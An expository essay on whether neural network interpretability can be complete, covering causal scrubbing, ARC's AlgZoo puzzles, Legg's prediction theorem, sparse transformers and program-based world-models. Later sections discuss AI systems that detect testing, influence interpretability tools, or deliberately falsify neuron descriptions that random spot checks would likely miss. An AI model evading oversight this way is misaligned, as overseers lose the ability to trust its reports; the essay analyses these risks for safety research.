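An AI agent can check its description of one neuron by experimenting on that neuron. It is harder to check that the descriptions leave nothing out, because that is a claim about everything they don't mention. Every label in the delivery robot's network could be accurate, and the labels could still omit the frozen loading bay camera, or an effect that appears only when two correctly labelled neurons activate together.

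### The last 3% and the pairs

Qwen3-32B, one of the models in Cammarata's neuron audits, has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons each, according to its published configuration. That makes 1,638,400 neurons, or 3,276,800 ends if each neuron's positive and negative ends are counted separately. If 3% of the ends remain unexplained, that leaves about 98,000. At ten minutes per end, 10,000 agents could go through them again in under two hours.

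Pairs of neurons are a much bigger problem. The model has about 1.34 trillion pairs, and 10,000 agents each checking one pair a second would need more than four years. Groups of three would take them about 2.3 million years. The wiring rules out few of these combinations, because every later layer reads from the same residual stream. Explaining the last 98,000 ends wouldn't help either, since Nanda's objection about the sock neuron applies even to neurons with perfect descriptions.

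Mike Winer, of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes the extreme case in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). Someone might reason that a single neuron can't be deceptive, analyse the network one neuron at a time, and conclude that the whole network isn't deceptive. Winer wants the pieces to be simple and also unable to "conspire", which in practice means that knowing what one piece does doesn't help predict what another does.

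Most pairs surely don't matter, but anyone who skips them needs a reason that covers all of them together. The commenter on Gao's essay raised the difficulty of finding one.

### What the tests in use would catch

Researchers have three main ways to test an explanation. Each would catch some omissions in an account of the robot and miss others.

Tigges and colleagues applied this test to their neuron descriptions by having an AI guess activations from the descriptions, then running the network on those guesses. The test is much harsher when researchers replace everything at once, because the errors accumulate. If replacing one layer preserved 99% of performance and the losses compounded, replacing all 64 layers would preserve only 53%.

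To test whether a small circuit is sufficient for a behaviour, researchers set every other part of the network to its average value and check whether the behaviour survives. Gao's group at OpenAI averages over all the training text, which makes the test stricter than averaging over text that resembles the task. A well-known 2022 circuit for a simple language task contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. According to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, the group can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, in models it trained from scratch to have few connections. Gao concedes that neurons picked at random from those models are generally much harder to interpret than the ones in the circuits.

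Causal scrubbing tests an explanation by swapping activations that the explanation implies are interchangeable. If the explanation says that a group of neurons represents only which floor the robot is on, researchers should be able to swap those neurons' activations between two runs on the third floor without changing anything important. If the neurons also store how crowded the corridor is, the swap will give the robot the wrong information about crowds, and its performance will drop. For parts that the explanation calls irrelevant, researchers can use activations from any run. This is the best of the three methods at exposing omissions, because researchers don't have to guess what they left out.

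Even so, the researchers may miss a rare omission. Suppose those neurons also store whether the camera has frozen, which happens on one run in 2,000. A swap can reveal this only if the camera froze in exactly one of the two runs, which is true of about one pair in 1,000. The chance that 500 random swaps include no such pair is about 61%. If one does come up, it changes a single result out of 500, and the researchers may take it for noise.

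Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether circuits that match their network on sampled inputs also match it on nearby ones. They studied small networks that recognise images such as handwritten digits and traffic signs, and used a program that can prove statements about networks to check whether each circuit's match held for every slight change to the sampled images. It held for between 9.5% and 46.5% of the circuits, depending on the dataset. When they required a proof at every step of the search, all the circuits passed and were only slightly larger, but finding one took between 3 and 50 minutes instead of a fraction of a second. Such proof programs can't yet handle the largest models. They also cover only the range of inputs that someone specifies, so they would cover a frozen picture only if it were in that range.

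### Why Gao is encouraged by zeros

Gao considers it good news that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests, because he thinks a field can advance as long as it can measure its progress and is far from the top of the scale. He points out that AI capabilities have advanced very fast even though nobody has defined artificial general intelligence precisely. Researchers can begin with weak tests and move to stricter ones as their methods improve. He hopes for a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, which might teach researchers how to make an interpretable GPT-2.

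He sees an incentive problem. A circuit that passes a stricter test looks no more impressive than an older circuit that passed a weaker one, so nobody wants to write the paper.

His argument works well for correctness but is weaker for completeness. The tests he describes measure how much performance an explanation preserves on average over the test inputs, and a rare fact has little effect on that average even when a method scores well above zero.

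A mathematician who commented on the essay asked whether people could explain a network on each small region of its inputs even if no single explanation held everywhere. These local explanations would be enough for a complete reading if they covered every input and someone could tell which one applied. But someone would still have to show that the regions left no gaps, which is again the problem of knowing that nothing was missed.

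### A network that researchers did explain

The network that adds numbers on a clock face is the classic example of a nearly complete account. Take 9 + 5 on a twelve-hour clock. The network represents 9 as an angle of 270° and 5 as 150°. The sum is 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock. A network doesn't store angles directly, but it can store their sines and cosines and combine them with the rule

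cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

It then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The correct answer, 2, scores 1, but 1 and 3 each score 0.87. To widen this gap, the network uses several clocks that run at different speeds and adds up their scores. With a second clock that runs five times as fast, the correct answer scores 2 in total and the best wrong answer scores 1.

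In 2022, Nanda and other researchers studied a model that did addition modulo 113. There are only 12,769 possible sums, so anyone could run all of them and be sure that no input gave an unexpected result. Nobody can run every possible input through a model that reads English.

Other researchers later used explanations of small networks to prove how well the networks perform. A proof that uses a network's structure can be much shorter than one that checks every input, so the length of the proof is a measure of how much someone has understood. Unexplained irregularities weaken these proofs, because whoever writes one has to assume the worst about anything they can't account for. That makes a proof a much better check on completeness than an average score.

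Even here, the account of one network may not apply to the next. IAIFI, an American institute for research on AI and physics, describes later findings of "a surprising diversity of solutions" to simple learning problems. Some networks average the two points on the clock face instead of adding the angles.

### AlgZoo

In January 2026 ARC published *AlgZoo*, a set of much smaller puzzles. Its networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and each performs a simple task such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC more or less fully understands one with 32 parameters, but has not fully understood one with 432 despite substantial effort.

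ARC also proposed a definition of full understanding. An explanation of a network has to estimate its accuracy by reasoning from its parameters, rather than by running it on some examples and assuming that the rest will be similar. ARC then counts, in bits, how much coincidence remains. A yes-or-no fact that could have gone either way counts as one bit. The explanation is complete if the total is no greater than the amount of selection that training applied in choosing the parameters. If the total is far greater, something the explanation leaves to chance must have a cause, so the explanation has missed some structure.

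ARC's smallest worked example has 10 parameters and finds the smaller of two numbers, x₀ and x₁. Its answer depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where the coefficients a₀ and a₁ take different values in six regions of the plane. The explanation goes as follows:

1. Check the signs of the 10 parameters, and whether four of them are larger or smaller than 1 in size. This costs 14 bits and establishes where the regions lie.
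2. In four of the regions, check which coefficient is larger. This costs 4 bits and guarantees the right answer there.
3. In the other two regions, check that the coefficients are equal to within one part in 2,048. This costs 11 bits for each region, or 22 in total.

The network goes wrong only in a narrow region where the coefficients don't quite match, which implies an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, close to the measured rate. The total is 40 bits, and ARC thinks training plausibly had to apply about that much selection.

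Checking region by region doesn't work for larger networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially as the calculation gets longer. For the network with 32 parameters, ARC used approximate symmetries to avoid checking every region.

The network with 432 parameters has 16 neurons and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC worked out roughly what five of the neurons do. One keeps track of the largest number so far, and others track the largest so far with one entry left out. Most of the remaining 11 are densely connected, and ARC could not match them to any clean design. ARC could use this approach to build a network by hand that reaches 99%, but that network has 22 neurons and isn't the one that training produced. Knowing a good way to do a task therefore does not prove that the network does it that way.

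In *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model :)*, a commenter took up the challenge and closely fitted four of the neurons with a formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another found that the network's internal state traces a spiral over time, and that a smaller correction indicates whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest. Removing almost any neuron greatly reduced the network's accuracy. When someone asked whether this could become an estimate of the network's accuracy, the second commenter was "getting close" but had not produced one.

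Nobody seems to have published a full solution since, and ARC's Jacob Hilton still described the networks as uninterpreted on 31 August 2026. *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) recommends an easier target than full understanding. The goal is to estimate a network's performance from its parameters at least as accurately as someone could by running examples with the same computing budget. That baseline is hard to beat, because running the 432-parameter network on 10,000 random lists measures its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points.

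In May 2026, ARC beat sampling for networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that follows an approximate probability distribution through the layers without running the network. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It also sometimes gave usable estimates for events 100 times too rare for sampling to detect, which a reader worried about frozen cameras would want. But the method relies on the parameters being random, and ARC expects trained networks to be much more difficult.

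ARC argues that because large language models can easily do these tasks, fully understanding a language model practically requires fully understanding such tiny networks. A model with a trillion parameters is more than two billion times as large as the one ARC could not fully explain. But size may not be the right measure. Cammarata found that larger networks have cleaner neurons, and a 16-neuron network may have to combine work that a large one can keep separate. ARC's standard is also stricter than a complete reading of a world-model requires, since a person can know every fact in a map without being able to calculate how often its owner will get lost. Still, no one has offered a better test of whether an explanation has left something out.

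### Several explanations can pass

Hadad and colleagues give a simple example of a network in which the usual test can't single out one explanation. Its two inputs are switches, and it has six parts:

- part 1 is on when switch 2 is up
- parts 2 and 3 are on when switch 1 is up
- parts 4 and 5 are on when the switches are in different positions
- part 6 is always off

The output is on when an odd number of parts are on, which happens exactly when switch 2 is up.

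One researcher could explain the output with part 1 alone, which copies switch 2. Another could explain it with parts 2 and 4, which combine information about both switches. If either researcher turns off all the other parts, the output stays correct for all four possible inputs. The two explanations give incompatible accounts of how the network works, and more data can't settle the matter because there are no other inputs.

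The example also shows how removing a circuit's parts one at a time can mislead. A circuit made of parts 1, 2 and 3 gives the right output, but so does part 1 alone, because parts 2 and 3 cancel each other out. Removing any single part breaks the circuit, so all three look essential.

Describing all six parts would avoid this ambiguity, which is a point in favour of complete reading, but someone would still have to decide which description of the whole to give people. Exhaustive searches of tiny trained networks found many circuits that reproduced the same behaviour and many algorithms that fitted the same circuit, so the problem also arises outside invented examples.

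We can learn even less from behaviour alone. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained 30 small networks on one task, and all reached 100% accuracy. Ten of them carried the answer in two units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four.

He et al. also measured how much work it takes to establish each kind of claim about a circuit. A researcher can prove that two attention heads are enough for a task by finding one pair that is, but proving that no smaller set is enough requires ruling out every smaller set. In language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, ruling out all the single heads took about 1,000 interventions. Ruling out all the pairs, which numbered between 56,280 and 165,600, took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions, or roughly two per pair.

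Of the 223 audited claims that some small set was enough, 220 were certified, as were all 118 claims that no smaller set was. This is encouraging for anyone who wants guarantees, since claims about what is absent can be proved with a number of interventions known roughly in advance. At the same rate, though, testing Qwen3-32B's pairs of neurons would take close to three trillion interventions, and would show only that no pair is enough by itself for one chosen task. It wouldn't rule out a pair that changes the robot's behaviour when a camera freezes.

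Researchers usually take less care, estimating a circuit's success rate on a batch of prompts and reporting the number. He and colleagues found that this led to claims that were wrong by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

### How hard the search can be

A network with only 50 parts has about a quadrillion possible circuits, so nobody can find the smallest one by trying them all. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025) that many versions of the search have no efficient method, assuming, as almost all computer scientists do, that certain famous problems have none either. Adolfi and van Rooij had already argued in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (2023) that neither overcoming every practical obstacle nor accepting approximate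 answers would remove this difficulty.

These theorems rule out a method that is fast on every possible network, but the networks people train could be much easier than the hardest ones. One step in Hadad and colleagues' search belongs to the same class of hard problems, yet standard software often solves it quickly. Less demanding searches are fast even in theory. Finding a working circuit that contains at least one essential part takes about 20 checks in a network with a million parts, because each check can halve the range that remains. However, that circuit may also contain many parts that do nothing.

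A complete reading doesn't always require finding the smallest circuit, so the theorems are a weaker objection to Ruthenis than they might seem. The ambiguity between explanations is a more direct problem for him because it occurs in ordinary small networks, not only in the worst case.

Winer describes a worst case in which a finished network's parameters are scrambled so that inspecting them is useless. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that nobody with realistic computing power can learn more from its code than its inputs and outputs already reveal. There is no obvious reason why ordinary training would do this to a network, though training against a probe would reward some concealment. ARC's answer is to watch training and record each new structure as it appears. Winer admits that ARC has not yet fully understood even one non-trivial example of turning such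 structure into better estimates.

### Models that change or resist reading

An AI that learns while in use never stops training, so anyone relying on watching its training would have to keep watching for as long as it is used. A study by He and colleagues followed a language model through the second half of its training and found that the smallest circuit for one task went from two attention heads to three and back to two, while accuracy barely changed. Someone relying on the earlier account of the circuit could not have told from the model's behaviour that it had changed. If the robot learned every night, and 10,000 agents needed a week to describe its neurons, the network would have changed seven times before they finished.

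Current models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, and a very capable AI that understood the interpretability tools used on it might also have some influence over what they found. By the time such an AI existed, people would probably be using other AIs to interpret it, and they would need some reason to trust those as well.

This is why Ruthenis, in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, called very advanced AIs "probably not safe to interpret". He doesn't see the danger of an AI redesigning itself as an objection to his plan, because he thinks that if nobody has aligned the AI by then, it will be too late anyway. But then people would have to finish both the reading and the check that it was complete while the AI was still too weak to interfere.

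## Whether a powerful world-model can stay simple enough to understand

Even if researchers could read everything in a network's world-model and prove that they had missed nothing, it might be too complicated for people to understand. A model that predicts the world well has to hold a great deal of information about it. Shane Legg proved a version of this in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006).

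### Why general predictors are complex

Legg studied programs that read a sequence of zeros and ones and guess the next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if, from some point on, it never makes another mistake. It can have as much time, memory and data as it needs. The complexity K of a sequence or a predictor is the length of the shortest program for it. Legg's theorem is that if a predictor p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, then

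K(p) > n − c,

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on p or n. The proof builds a sequence that defeats the predictor:

1. Ask p for its first guess and write down the opposite digit. Show p what is written so far, ask for the next guess, write down the opposite again, and carry on forever.
2. A program for this sequence needs only a copy of p and a short loop that flips each guess. The sequence's complexity is therefore at most K(p) + c.
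3. p gets every digit wrong, so it never learns the sequence. Since p learns everything of complexity up to n, this sequence must have a complexity greater than n, which means that K(p) + c > n.

For example, take a predictor that guesses 0 at first and then always expects the last digit to repeat. The sequence that contradicts its every guess is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which is easy to continue.

The theorem covers only predictors that learn every sequence up to some complexity. A simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always guesses 0 will learn a sequence that starts with a million random digits and continues with zeros forever. The sequences that only a complex predictor can learn are also extraordinarily slow to compute. If some program produces the nth digit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, a single short predictor will learn the sequence by trying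 every program up to a certain length. An office building's records are surely no harder to generate than that, so this predictor should be able to learn them.

But that short predictor would be useless in practice, because after 100 digits it would have to run about 2¹⁰¹ programs for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, or roughly 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps. Legg points out that his proof also works for measures of complexity that count computing time, because flipping a digit takes almost no time. A very general predictor therefore can't be both short and fast.

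He also proved that past a complexity of perhaps 1,000 bits, nobody can prove that a particular predictor is this general. Otherwise a short program could search through all possible proofs and print the first predictor proved to be this general. That program would be a short description of the predictor, but predictors this general have no short description. So a person could follow every line of a powerful predictor and still be unable to prove how much it can learn.

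### Consulting a model page by page

A commenter on Ruthenis's research agenda cited the theorem as a main reason to doubt that any model could be both powerful and easy to interpret. Ruthenis replied that something can be very complex without being tangled. Nobody can hold Wikipedia in their head, but people use it easily because they look up only the page they need. He thinks the world also divides into small modules that people can understand separately.

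He is right about the theorem, but it limits how short a model can be and doesn't settle whether a world-model can be arranged like Wikipedia. Suppose the delivery robot's model has ten million entries, each referring to ten others. The owners want to know whether a parcel will be safe in the loading bay overnight, so they start at "loading bay" and follow the references five levels down. If all ten references matter every time, they may have to read 111,111 entries, which would take nearly a year of full-time work at a minute each. If only two matter each time, they have to read 63, which takes about an hour.

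Reading page by page therefore works only if most references are irrelevant to most questions and the reader can tell which ones matter without following them all. A reader who doesn't already know that the camera freezes after a power cut would think it safe to skip the reference from "loading bay" to "power supply".

The parts also have to keep their meaning when they work together. Parts of a network act on each other, unlike Wikipedia articles, where an error in the article on Norway doesn't change the one on methanol. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, 2025) describes how researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the group of neurons that seemed to handle one task in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. When they changed the format of the task slightly, those neurons did worse at it, so other parts of the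 network were probably involved too.

### Methanol

The methanol example from the comments on *The Plan − 2025 Update* shows that someone can understand a model without understanding its answers. The program that simulates the molecules divides cleanly into entries for the atoms, entries for the forces between them, and a loop that moves everything forward in tiny steps. But nobody can follow why the simulated melting point is −98°C and not −96°C.

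The simulation would pass all three tests for a complete reading. It includes everything in the model, it is faithful because it is the model, and people can understand it. But if the robot's owners ask why the model predicts trouble in the loading bay, the only answer may be that the simulation produced that result.

The example also makes simulations look more accurate than they are. According to *Martini on the Rocks*, simulations that track every atom typically miss the measured melting points of organic compounds by about 40 degrees, so they can't be relied on to tell −98 from −96 either. The same study found an error almost five times as large for Martini 3, a simpler model that treats small groups of atoms as single particles.

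People who need answers quickly have a reason to give up the readable version. If a simulation takes an hour per substance, screening ten million substances on one computer would take more than 1,100 years. A trained network that takes a millisecond per substance would finish in under three hours. The network is faster because it stores shortcuts in its parameters, and people would struggle to understand those shortcuts. Legg's theorem implies the same trade-off between shortness and speed.

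### Noise and terabytes

A learning process may end up unreadable even if people understand how it started. In *Glass box learners want to be black box*, Wyeth speculates that somebody could write a fairly short algorithm for intelligence, but that it would change itself as it learned until it looked like noise. Part of his evidence is that trained language models are complicated even though the algorithms for training and running them are fairly simple. He also points out that a perfectly compressed object always looks like noise, because any visible pattern could be used to compress it further.

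That last point is a difficulty for Ruthenis's plan to find a readable world-model by looking for the shortest one. He can answer that compressed data looks like noise only to someone who lacks the key, and that his compressor would have to include the key, written in Python. But Wikipedia is a poor guide to what the output would look like. It is easy to read partly because it is redundant. Articles restate facts from other articles, and every sentence contains words that a reader could have guessed. A compressor would remove all of that. Ruthenis would probably have to put some of it back, which would make the model longer, and nobody has worked out how much a reader needs.

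A commenter on Wyeth's post asked whether a fact like "tires are usually black" would be in the source code of a readable AI. If it is, the code must also contain countless similar facts, and the commenter expected it to be horribly complicated. If it isn't, the code only describes how to learn, and the facts are stored elsewhere. Ruthenis wants the first kind of program, a huge one that contains the facts, and is betting that it would be complicated but still understandable.

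Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that people could grasp a full account of an advanced model. Its parameters fill terabytes, and they think it unlikely that anyone could compress its behaviour into a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If somebody could, the model itself could probably have been far smaller. This is a good argument against short explanations, but a complete account could be a terabyte long. One person reading 250 words a minute would need about 5,600 years of full-time work to read it. About 5,600 people could divide it up and finish in a year, but only if each share made sense without the others.

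Their argument about exceptions is harder to answer. Much of a model's complexity handles cases that no simple rule covers, and those cases are often the dangerous ones. Shortening an account to its main features removes the exceptions first. An account of the robot that a manager could read in an afternoon would explain the map, the lifts and the door times, but would very likely leave out the frozen camera.

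### World-models written as programs

People sometimes claim that any model simple enough to understand is too simple to be useful. World-models written as program code are a direct test of this claim, and so far they work in small worlds.

PoE-World, a 2025 system, uses a language model to write many small programs, each covering one regularity in a video game, such as a ball bouncing off a paddle. It predicts what happens next by multiplying the programs' probabilities, after adjusting each program's influence to fit what has happened in the game so far. Suppose one rule about the robot's building gives an 80% chance that a door is open and another gives 60%. With equal influence, the combined chance is 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.08), or about 86%. PoE-World learned models of Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, a game about exploring a maze of rooms, from only a few observations. A planner using these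 models could also handle levels it had not seen before.

Each small program is easy to read, but a prediction is harder to understand because it can depend on all of them and on how much influence each one has. OneLife, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, reduces this problem by giving each law a condition and an effect. Only the laws whose conditions hold affect a prediction, so someone who wants to know what a nearby zombie will do can ignore the laws about mining. This is close to what page-by-page reading requires. OneLife learned from a single unguided attempt at a version of Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools, and beat a strong competing method in 16 of 23 test scenarios.

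Both systems received each scene as a list of objects, so they never had to identify the objects from pictures. OneLife's developers rebuilt the game to supply such a list. The systems therefore skipped much of the problem that Ruthenis calls truesight, and the readable part might not stay as tidy if they had to solve it.

Readable names in code can also mislead. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* argues that checking whether a part labelled "tree" really tracks trees is no easier than checking a neuron. The label may even make things worse, because readers may wrongly think they understand the part. Code that makes predictions is somewhat easier to check than a bare label, since anyone can run a rule about locked doors against a year of records and count the mistakes. But that only works for things somebody has recorded.

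Engineers who design controllers for vehicles and robots sometimes mix the two approaches. They let a neural network turn camera pictures into a few physical quantities, such as position and speed, and use ordinary equations to predict how those quantities change. Training fills in unknown constants, such as friction. Suppose a trolley in the loading bay is rolling at two metres a second and loses a tenth of its speed every second. The equations predict that it will roll about 5.1 metres in three seconds. If the camera has frozen, the network will keep giving the same position, and the mismatch with the prediction will be obvious.

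People can read and check the equations, but the network that interprets the pictures is as hard to understand as any other network. The approach is also much better suited to trolleys than to tenants, because nobody has equations for what tenants will do.

### Networks with most of the connections removed

Another way to get a readable model is to train a neural network with very few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers, the design behind today's language models, to predict Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest numbers in each table of parameters and set the rest to zero, gradually increasing the share of zeros from almost none. In the sparsest networks, only about one parameter in 1,000 was nonzero.

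They then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to end a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it with every other part of the network frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those they found in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. At the end of the text, an attention head finds the place the first neuron marked and copies what the second recorded. These parts have 41 connections in total to the rest of the network, so a reader could reasonably hope to understand them without knowing the task in advance.

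Another circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted from this mechanism that the circuit would fail on long lists. For example, if it needs an average of 0.15 to detect a list inside another list, two opening brackets in ten words give 0.2, but the same two in twenty words give only 0.1, so the circuit misses the inner list. When they tested long lists, the whole network made this mistake, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability. Predicting a failure from the mechanism before seeing it is much better evidence of understanding than giving a plausible description.

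Sparse networks like these need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary networks of similar ability. A model that would normally cost $100 million to train would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion. Making a network sparser also makes it less capable, although a larger network with the same number of non-zero parameters is both more capable and easier to understand. Gao and colleagues have not yet kept networks understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters, while the largest ordinary models have trillions. They don't expect anyone to train a frontier model this way.

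Even at this size, the parts are not always easy to separate from the rest of the network. The bracket circuit and the parts that support it have about 1,500 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers thought the circuit would be hard to trace without already knowing the task. They studied only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several neurons that also did other jobs. The researchers also accept that more capable models may do complex things in ways that have no simple description.

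OpenAI's researchers therefore hope to use sparse networks to study ordinary ones. They trained a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse network's record of which type of quotation mark had opened and translated that change across, the ordinary network became much more likely to write the other type. A second test, on when a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. For frontier models, they suggest using bridges only for a narrow subject such as deception, which would explain only part of the model.

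In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to explain single parameters across all the text a network was trained on. They deleted one parameter at a time and recorded where the network's predictions changed. A language model then wrote short Python functions to describe those places. A function passed if restoring the parameter only where the function applied repaired at least three-quarters of the damage, and restoring it only everywhere else repaired no more than a quarter.

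| Network | Parameters explained, on the text used to write the description | Parameters reliably explained on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on code by Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, trained on general text | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages exclude parameters that are exactly zero, which need no explanation. Sparse training clearly helps, but even in the best network, 85% of the nonzero parameters had no reliable short description. The descriptions cover only when a parameter matters, not what it does. These results are compatible with Cammarata's claim that most neurons in ordinary networks are readable, because a neuron can have a clear overall role even if its thousands of connections make no sense individually.

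### When AI does the reading

No person wrote any of those descriptions. The sparse networks have tens of thousands of non-zero parameters. At ten minutes each, 50,000 parameters would take a person about four years of full-time work. For a large model, AI would have to do nearly all the reading, and people would check samples.

Random samples are good at catching ordinary mistakes. Suppose an AI writes ten million descriptions of the robot's network, and people check 3,000 at random and find nothing wrong. They can then be 95% confident that fewer than about one description in 1,000 is wrong, which still allows for nearly 10,000 wrong ones. If the AI has deliberately falsified only five, the chance that the sample contains any of them is about 0.15%.

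Descriptions written as code reduce how much people have to trust the AI that wrote them. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim didn't need to know whether the language model was honest or competent, because they could run each function on new text and see whether it worked. This test was necessary because many descriptions that fitted the original text failed it, as the table shows. They repeated their main results with language models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and sparse networks did better each time. Models from different companies are less likely to make the same mistakes, though they have learned from much of the same text.

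Checking whether an AI chose the right descriptions to show is harder than checking the descriptions themselves. If a robot's owners ask whether anything could make the robot leave a parcel unattended, the AI might search ten million descriptions and return 20. A person can test those 20 in an afternoon, but nobody can check the millions it left out, so the owners have to trust the AI's judgement about what was relevant.

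This would not meet the stricter of the earlier definitions of people understanding the model, because people would be handing most of the work to other systems. AI readers could get people most of the way to the looser definition, which allows plenty of time for each question, because anyone could trace an answer to the functions behind it and test them.

Scientists also rely on experiments they haven't repeated, but they have rivals with a motive to prove them wrong, whereas the AI that interprets a network might be closely related to it. The robot's owners could understand every step of the answer about the parcel and still have to trust the AI's claim that the camera didn't affect it.
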